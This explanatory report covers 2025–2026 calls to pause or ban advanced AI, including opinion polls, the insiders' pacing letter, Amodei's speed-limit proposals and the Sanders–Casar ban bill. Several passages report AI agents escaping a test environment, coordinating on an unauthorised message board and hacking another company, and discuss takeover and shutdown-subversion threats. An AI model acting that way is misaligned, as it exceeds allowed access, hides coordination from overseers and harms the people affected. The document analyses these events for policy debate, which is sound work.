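AIPI described the ban as temporary, lasting until research proves the systems safe. A campaigner could quote the first row as proof that Americans want a ban, and an opponent the second as proof that they don't. AIPI thinks people who chose the ban in the first row were mostly rejecting the absence of rules, which seems right.

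The question in the second row also has a weakness, because it offered voters standards that would prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons and prevent AI from evading human control. Anyone who believes that standards can do this has little reason to want a ban. Supporters of a halt doubt that they can, and AIPI did not ask voters what they would want if the standards failed.

In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This requirement is close to the first condition in the superintelligence statement. The result need not contradict the finding that only 21% preferred a ban, since many people would call such a requirement a safety standard.

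But the 82% may also be too high, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. At least 82% agreed with each of AIPI's three agree-or-disagree statements, while the figures for its eight other questions about oversight ranged from 59% to 78%. The questions also differed in content, so the gap is not an exact measure of this tendency. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites an Ipsos survey from March 2026 in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with it. Someone can sincerely hold both views, but a politician could use the second to argue for going faster. Pollsters can largely avoid the problem by offering two opposing statements, as AIPI did in its forced-choice questions.

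The way a poll mentions China can also change the answer. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful development to manage the risks to the United States and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten chose careful development. In March 2026, the pollster Scott Rasmussen asked 1,000 registered voters which was riskier, limited regulation or strict regulation that might let a country like China take the lead. According to Napolitan News Service (2026), 43% said limited regulation, 33% said strict regulation and 23% were unsure. Fox presented China as a reason to move quickly, while Rasmussen presented losing the lead to China as a possible result of strict regulation, and the cautious position had far less support in Rasmussen's poll.

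The Sanders and Casar bill had majority support in a poll that offered no milder alternative. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters in September about a temporary pause on advanced AI combined with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Support was 68% and opposition 25%, but respondents could not back only one of the two measures. Later that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

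### Who paid for the question

FLI commissioned the poll it released with the superintelligence statement. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. According to the poll's slides (Future of Life Institute, 2025), just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until such proof exists, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. More than a third of the sample therefore endorsed both halting advanced AI and developing it slowly. These respondents clearly wanted more caution but had probably not settled on a policy.

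5% of those surveyed supported fast, unregulated development. In Hardin's press release, Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95% includes everyone who did not pick that option, even people with no opinion.

A sponsor can influence a poll's results without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions, the alternatives and the headline. AIPI has published its full question wording, so critics can check for such influence. Its June results also suit its own position, since it favours mandatory standards and they beat every alternative. But when pollsters with no stake in a pause ask generally about the speed of AI development, they find much the same discontent as the campaigners do.

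British opinion looks similar. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, which lobbies legislators for a ban, and TIME published the results. Of those surveyed, 60% favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. As in the United States, more people (87%) favoured a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

### Party, age and experience with AI

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026. The center did not ask about a pause, but its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives unusually detailed results by group.

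| Group | Expect AI to be good for the US | Expect it to be bad | Say government has regulated too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 18% | 39% | 68% |
| Democrats | 15% | 41% | 80% |
| Republicans | 22% | 36% | 58% |
| Aged 18–29 | 11% | 47% | 74% |
| Aged 65 and over | 21% | 30% | 70% |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 9% | 54% | 71% |
| Heavy users | 29% | 29% | 63% |

People who use AI a lot are much more hopeful about it, but most of them still want more regulation. Wider use has not made the public as a whole more favourable. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans using AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51% in a year. Over the same period, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points to 55%.

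Polls conflict on which age groups are most worried about AI. Annenberg found the youngest adults the most pessimistic, but AIPI found them the least concerned, at 41% of those aged 18 to 34 against 73% of those 65 and over. The two pollsters asked different questions and used different kinds of samples. Annenberg used a panel recruited at random, which is usually more reliable than a voluntary one, especially for young people. Fox's December poll was closer to Annenberg's result, with voters under 30 more inclined to caution.

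The gap between the parties depends on the question. In AIPI's survey, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should have to demonstrate control before building AI smarter than humans. Data for Progress found that 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported the Sanders and Casar proposal. The parties were much further apart on working with other countries, which most plans for a ban require. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

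### AI researchers

AI researchers were more divided than the public. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a late 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts asked them what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Only about 5% chose "much slower", the option nearest to a pause, but 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

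About 15% of those invited took part, so the sample may overrepresent researchers with strong views in either direction. The survey is also three years old, and AI has changed a lot since then. It is still a useful check on the open letters, because the researchers who sign a letter are those who already agree with it.

### Did the calls change opinion?

Concern about the speed of AI has probably grown since 2023. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of Americans surveyed that year thought AI development was too fast, and 19% were unsure. In February 2026, 63% thought AI was advancing too fast and 16% were unsure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The pause letter and the superintelligence statement came out between the two surveys, but AI use also grew enormously, so the rise can't be attributed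 to the calls.

Shorter intervals between surveys make it easier to look for the effect of a single call. Pew asks every year whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 50% of respondents were more concerned than excited in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. FLI published its statement between the two surveys, but the two-point increase is small enough to be due to chance.

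The warnings of September 2026 from inside the AI companies got far more attention. Between 24 and 28 September the AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 adults, and 64% said AI was developing too quickly, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. That is almost the same as Pew's figure from February. AP-NORC recorded almost nobody as unsure, so a fairer comparison uses only people who gave an opinion:

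Pew, February: 63 ÷ (63 + 19 + 2) = 75%

AP-NORC, September: 64 ÷ (64 + 27 + 8) ≈ 65%

The pollsters worded their questions differently, so their results don't show that concern fell or surged. Results also vary between pollsters around the same time. An Economist/YouGov poll in May found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In mid-September, Gold (2026) reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* that half of voters thought so.

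To isolate the effect of a call, a pollster would have to ask the same question just before and just after it, ideally comparing people who had and had not heard of it. YouGov ran its first poll too late for that, and told people about the letter as part of the question. Based on these polls, it looks unlikely that opinion shifted suddenly by a large amount after the 2025 statement or the September warnings. The polls cannot show what people would think now if nobody had called for a pause.

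Annenberg's polls found that opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in the summer. Most of the summer sample had also been interviewed in the earlier poll, and their views on AI's overall impact and on regulation hardly changed.

### Priorities and the 2026 elections

People can support a measure without caring much about it. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten respondents called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But respondents could give every goal on the list that rating, and about as many gave it to protecting workers. The Argument, a political magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. About a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, yet only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

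That helps explain how politicians behaved before the November 2026 midterm elections. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that likely Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding Sanders's proposal. Midterm candidates in both parties were more willing to support a pause on building data centres, and 70% of voters opposed building them in their own community. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted a one-year moratorium.

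William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the House in the same state, called for a pause on both AI models and data centres. We can't tell from his votes whether people supported him for the pause on models, the pause on data centres, or other reasons. Voters who wanted AI development to slow down also had no obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% of respondents trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

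A few days before the election, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Superintelligence does not have the "strong public buy-in" that FLI's statement requires. But few voters considered AI a priority, so their opposition is poor evidence of how they voted. If AI influenced the November results, local anger about data centres is a more likely reason than support for a pause on training.

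## Why did AI companies' own staff and chiefs ask for a slower pace in 2026?

Before 2026, most of the people who publicly called for a halt worked outside the AI companies. Insiders joined them as AI did more of the companies' own research. In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that Claude models produced more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). They thought this was leading towards recursive self-improvement, and they wanted the industry to have a way to pause.

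A company can write eight times as much code without improving its models eight times as fast. Better evidence came in November, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

### The pacing letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, starts from the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. Capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories' only request was therefore that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace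 the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown, and did not specify what tools they wanted. Experts told Nolan that the companies wanted a neutral party to verify that any slowdown was real and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause".

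Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought people might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Dean Ball, who had called the superintelligence statement silly before he joined OpenAI, also signed. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one.

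The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and its website later listed 1,171. The programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 a few days after the launch. Amodei and four of his Anthropic co-founders signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, Google's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

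Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count by Andrew Trask from the evening of the launch. The shares are rough because Trask took employee numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

A small minority of the staff signed, but a much larger share of the best-known people did. Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, was conspicuously absent. Days before the launch, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The disclosure probably encouraged people to sign.

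Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies "could just stop". The signatories had already cited competitive pressure as an obstacle. That is a good answer for an engineer who cannot decide what the company does, but a weaker one for Amodei, who can. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the American labs slowed down. His question is a reason to want an international effort, as the signatories did, but it does not show that China would join one.

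Nate Soares of MIRI thought the signatories were still putting their case too mildly. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop" before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but thought many of the signatories would not have signed it.

### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September Amodei asked for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. The second was the OpenAI incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Less severe incidents had happened elsewhere,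 including at Anthropic, so he did not treat the OpenAI incident as one company's failure.

He still thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. Studying their alignment risks felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models now fail in ways researchers can learn from, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

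This explains why he changed his mind about alignment research, but it answers the 2023 letter less fully. Yoshua Bengio wanted the six-month pause partly so that governments could learn to audit AI systems, which they could have started doing with GPT-4.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
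2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", only taking enough time to make models safe and have outsiders confirm that they are.

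Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to Parekh. Musk had also backed the 2023 letter, just after founding xAI. Agreeing with the essay committed the chief executives to little, because the second step would not bind them until everyone had settled its terms.

### The November proposals

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. It would have five parts:

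1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Outside testing.** Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block releases, internal use and training.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The access Anthropic had offered voluntarily would become compulsory.
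4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. **Pacing.** Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fourth proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, which Amodei described as a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters training data, which has caused little alarm. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without human involvement or understanding. He thought models could not yet do this but might soon be able to, and that no company should let them.

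A waiting period would slow this loop without anyone having to say exactly where it becomes dangerous. Researchers would keep using the previous model while they tested the new one. But regulators would have to decide what counts as "significantly" more capable, and a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

For the fifth part, Amodei considered either limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research or holding back models that lack adequate safeguards. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei was open to both but preferred holding back models, because that gives companies a reason to build safer technology. The AI Futures Project prefers limiting computing power. Computing power is easier to measure than the quality of safeguards, but a fixed limit also holds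 back a company with excellent safeguards.

Amodei wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. He also thought companies should be liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they had complied with the federal law, according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

He continued to oppose a general pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expected enormous benefits from it, and believed companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

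### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was still not satisfied. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. Separately, the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers to detect misuse. Johnson treats the two decisions as one and describes the six weeks as a delay to a release.

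As an experiment, the company also adopted a 14-day waiting period during which it will not use a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety researchers may use it. It moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior people, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Staff from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now work inside the company as evaluators.

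Amodei called the six-week delay to pretraining "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

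Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is a poor measure of the long-term cost, but it suggests that a listed company can announce a delay of this size without alarming its shareholders.

### Agreed limits and how to measure them

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The 2025 superintelligence statement had a similar safety condition, but under this proposal the labs would agree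 on the limits among themselves.

They suggested using the measure that Pachocki had put forward eight days earlier. A model's pretraining loss is lower when it gives the actual next token a higher probability, and perplexity expresses the same result in a more intuitive form:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI has tracked this since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onwards it has tested its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. In terms of perplexity, that is a fall from

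e^0.99 ≈ 2.7

to

e^0.76 ≈ 2.1

A fairly small change in the score corresponded to an enormous change in ability, so labs that shared a limit would have to measure the score precisely.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. He published the company's figures but pointed out that each lab tests its models on its own private code, so nobody can compare the scores. The labs could choose a common text instead, but would then have to make sure nobody trained on it.

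Kaplan's other objection, which is harder to fix, is that labs would do more reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining, if they limited only pretraining. He argued that this "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning accounts for the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan did not reject shared limits, and he raised the possibility of having evaluators inside the labs. Neither of OpenAI's essays mentions outside checks, without which each lab would run its own test and report its own score.

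### Self-interest and self-policing

Critics had suspected Anthropic's motives since June, when it called for a way to pause days after confidentially filing to sell shares. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that sceptics saw such warnings as a business strategy. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thought the big companies were all joining a "hype train".

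Five days after Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial pressure could produce a race to the bottom. But he added that Anthropic was winning that race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. He doubted that the industry should police itself, however sincere Amodei was.

Amodei's November proposal answers much of Karpf's objection, because the government would set the rules and could block a company's training runs. The objection applies better to Altman and Brockman's plan, which has no outside enforcer, and to Anthropic's voluntary measures, which the company calls experiments and can abandon.

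David Sacks, who had opposed even voluntary government testing in May, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Large companies can afford evaluators and audits more easily than new competitors can, but the plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up would not have to comply until it had nearly caught up. The waiting period would also restrict the leader most, since a company that is behind has fewer new models that advance the frontier. Amodei also asked that companies remain liable for harm after complying and invited states to add stricter rules, which a company writing a law for its own protection would be unlikely to do. Sacks's charge is more plausible for the testing rules, because much would depend on who ran the agency.

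On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one.

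Several chief executives praised the same essay, but that is weak evidence of an agreement, especially as their companies went on competing. A common ceiling on capabilities would look much more like an agreement. This is a practical reason to prefer Amodei's law to a private deal, because companies can obey the same statute without agreeing on anything with each other. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

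### Supporters of a halt

People who wanted a ban thought the companies were offering far too little. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic over AI safety.

In September the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow down to 50. After the November essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought 85 would have been more accurate. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would take Anthropic to the point where it could no longer stop its AI, and that nobody made any progress during each wait. The 14-day rule would then gain

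6 × 14 = 84 days

On the same generous assumptions, Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would gain between 360 and 540 days. That would roughly provide the "extra year or two" he had wanted in September. But companies do make progress while they wait, since they still have their previous models. Lifland's model allows for this and gives much smaller delays:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
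|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland's estimate of the longer wait also assumes that the rule applies to every small improvement from January 2027. If he is roughly right, the minimum wait would be much shorter than Amodei said he needed. An agency could lengthen the wait, and limits on training might add more time.

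Lifland welcomed the waiting period but wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused and was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown cannot be enough. He and Amodei differ mostly because Amodei is more optimistic about how quickly companies can make AI safe.

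Häggström wants Anthropic to stop without waiting for anyone, a proposal supporters call "SURA", for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Amodei refuses because he thinks careful companies can improve the whole industry by example, which he calls a "race to the top". He says that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, the rivals become more interested in that practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz agrees that the effect is real but thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". He thinks competitors are copying both the good practices and the rush to superintelligence.

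### What the companies released

The companies held some models back. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". Late that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This went further than anything a leading lab is known to have done in response to the 2023 letter.

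The pause was short enough for OpenAI to stay competitive. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, and on 17 November the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it second in the world, behind Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2. Two months after Amodei's first essay, the two companies that had done the most to hold models back had the two strongest models on the market.

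There is less evidence that Hassabis and Musk, who also backed the September call, have acted on it. Constantin notes in the report on Anthropic's delay that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent progress the day before Amodei asked Congress to limit self-improvement. Musk predicted in November that his next model, Grok 5, would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

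## What have legislatures and governments done with calls for a ban since 2025?

No country is known to have a binding pause on frontier training or a binding ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress on 23 September 2026, about two weeks after the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill with a similar aim in the British House of Commons. Neither bill has become law. The American bill is much stricter than the speed limit on AI that Dario Amodei asked Congress for that November.

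### The data-centre bill

Sanders first sought to stop the construction of new data centres, where companies train and run AI. He introduced a Senate bill on 25 March 2026 and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt construction "until legislation is enacted that safeguards the public" from AI's dangers. It would also bar companies from upgrading existing data centres and from exporting advanced chips to countries without similar protections. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee.

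Many opponents of data centres dislike the energy they use or don't want one nearby. According to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez also wanted to allow time for strong federal rules on AI. The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section* (2026), shows that the bill's opening findings quote AI industry leaders, including Amodei, who predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

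*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, mentions two more recent remarks. Demis Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would pause too. Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. Halting data center construction only in the United States would not meet either man's condition.

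It would not stop training in existing data centres either. xAI's Colossus cluster started with 100,000 Nvidia chips. If they are H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, a training run of 10^25 operations, about half of GPT-4's estimated total, takes

10^25 ÷ (100,000 × 0.4 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^5 seconds

or about three days. The bill would therefore slow AI mainly in later years, as companies came to need larger clusters than they had. They could also build abroad, although the export rule would make that harder in countries without AI safety laws.

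### From data centres to a ban

In August Sanders wrote to Sam Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg to demand that they pause AI development. *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Sanders quoted their own safety pledges and warned that the Senate would act if they did not pause. On 3 September he announced the ban. Axios noted that it was unclear how much support the bill would get, because Sanders had not yet released the full text.

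Sanders's main evidence was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Independent testers found that about 1,200 agents had reached an unauthorised message board and exchanged some 70,000 messages in a week, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). Around 700 of them then took part in the attack. *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) quotes several of the messages, including "Sacrifice rational", as well as Ajeya Cotra, an independent investigator, who thought the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

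Sanders also cited the pacing letter's warning that capabilities could outrun people's ability to control AI. Its signatories had asked only for tools to slow down later, but he used their warning as evidence of the danger and drew a much stronger conclusion. When he introduced the bill, he said that people racing towards a cliff "don't just ease up on the gas pedal", which seemed to reject pacing altogether.

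### What the bill would forbid

The bill would ban anyone from building or deploying a system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. The first, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second covers AI that could devise and execute a plan to destroy or disempower humanity.

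The sponsors appear to have narrowed the first definition before introducing the bill. In their summary of 3 September, Sanders and Casar included any AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. An AI as good as a competent professional at most office work would probably meet that definition but not the later one. They did not specify in the summary whether "human" meant an average person or the best expert, which matters a great deal for models that already beat most people at mathematics and programming.

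The second definition depends on what a system could do to people, however narrow its abilities. In the summary, these capabilities included overthrowing or undermining the US government. Max Tegmark had suggested almost the same test in his 2025 debate with Dean Ball.

Unlike the superintelligence statement, the bill has no conditions for lifting the ban. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public wanted it, Congress would have to pass another law to lift it.

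The bill also covers systems well short of superintelligence. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, it would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Common Dreams reports that the bill would also prohibit programs that can subvert shutdown commands. ControlAI's plan for national laws takes the same approach.

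Because the bill forbids possession, it could affect people who have never trained a model. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is very good at reasoning about software vulnerabilities, and anyone can download its weights. If a court decided that this skill amounted to the hacking trait, an American with a copy on a hard drive would be breaking the law.

### The pause and the models above the threshold

The bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI systems, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10^25 operations or more. The European Union uses the same threshold but does not require companies to stop training systems above it.

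Most frontier companies do not publish their training compute, so the table uses outside estimates and the usual formula. The figures for the three Chinese models of 2026 are based on an assumed 15 trillion training tokens.

| Model | Estimated training compute | At or above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 9.4 × 10^24 | Just below |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | No |
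| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.4 × 10^24 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | No |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.6 × 10^24 | No |

Kimi K3's place depends on the assumption about its training text. It would reach the threshold at

10^25 ÷ (6 × 104 × 10^9) ≈ 1.6 × 10^13 tokens

or 16 trillion, only one trillion more. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 operations, but they could still be well above the bill's threshold.

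The threshold would therefore cover GPT-4, which is more than three years old and far behind the frontier, but perhaps none of the strong Chinese models in the table. An American company could legally train a model as large as GLM-5.3 during the pause, unless the model turned out to have a precursor trait. The threshold still has a practical advantage, because a company can estimate a run's compute before the run starts but may discover a precursor trait only afterwards.

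### A new department

The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so its length is hard to predict. The Senate could prolong it for months by being slow to confirm the department's leaders, and a president who disliked the pause could end it by hiring quickly and issuing weak rules.

After that, every company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Developers would also need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, according to Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026). The department would monitor frontier systems from development onwards, with advice from a board of independent experts. It would also supervise companies as they removed dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence that was built.

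People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The United States would also use treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls to prevent other countries from building superintelligence.

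### Would it ban the AI people already use?

In Reason, Del Schlangen argued that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already run. His best evidence is a press release in which the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions. The bill forbids systems with either ability. Schlangen called it debatable whether AI has "greatly" accelerated research at Anthropic, where METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. But the bill would ban a system that can automate the research, however much it speeds up the work.

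Schlangen also complained that the bill punishes people for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done, and that its criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement once, without defining it.

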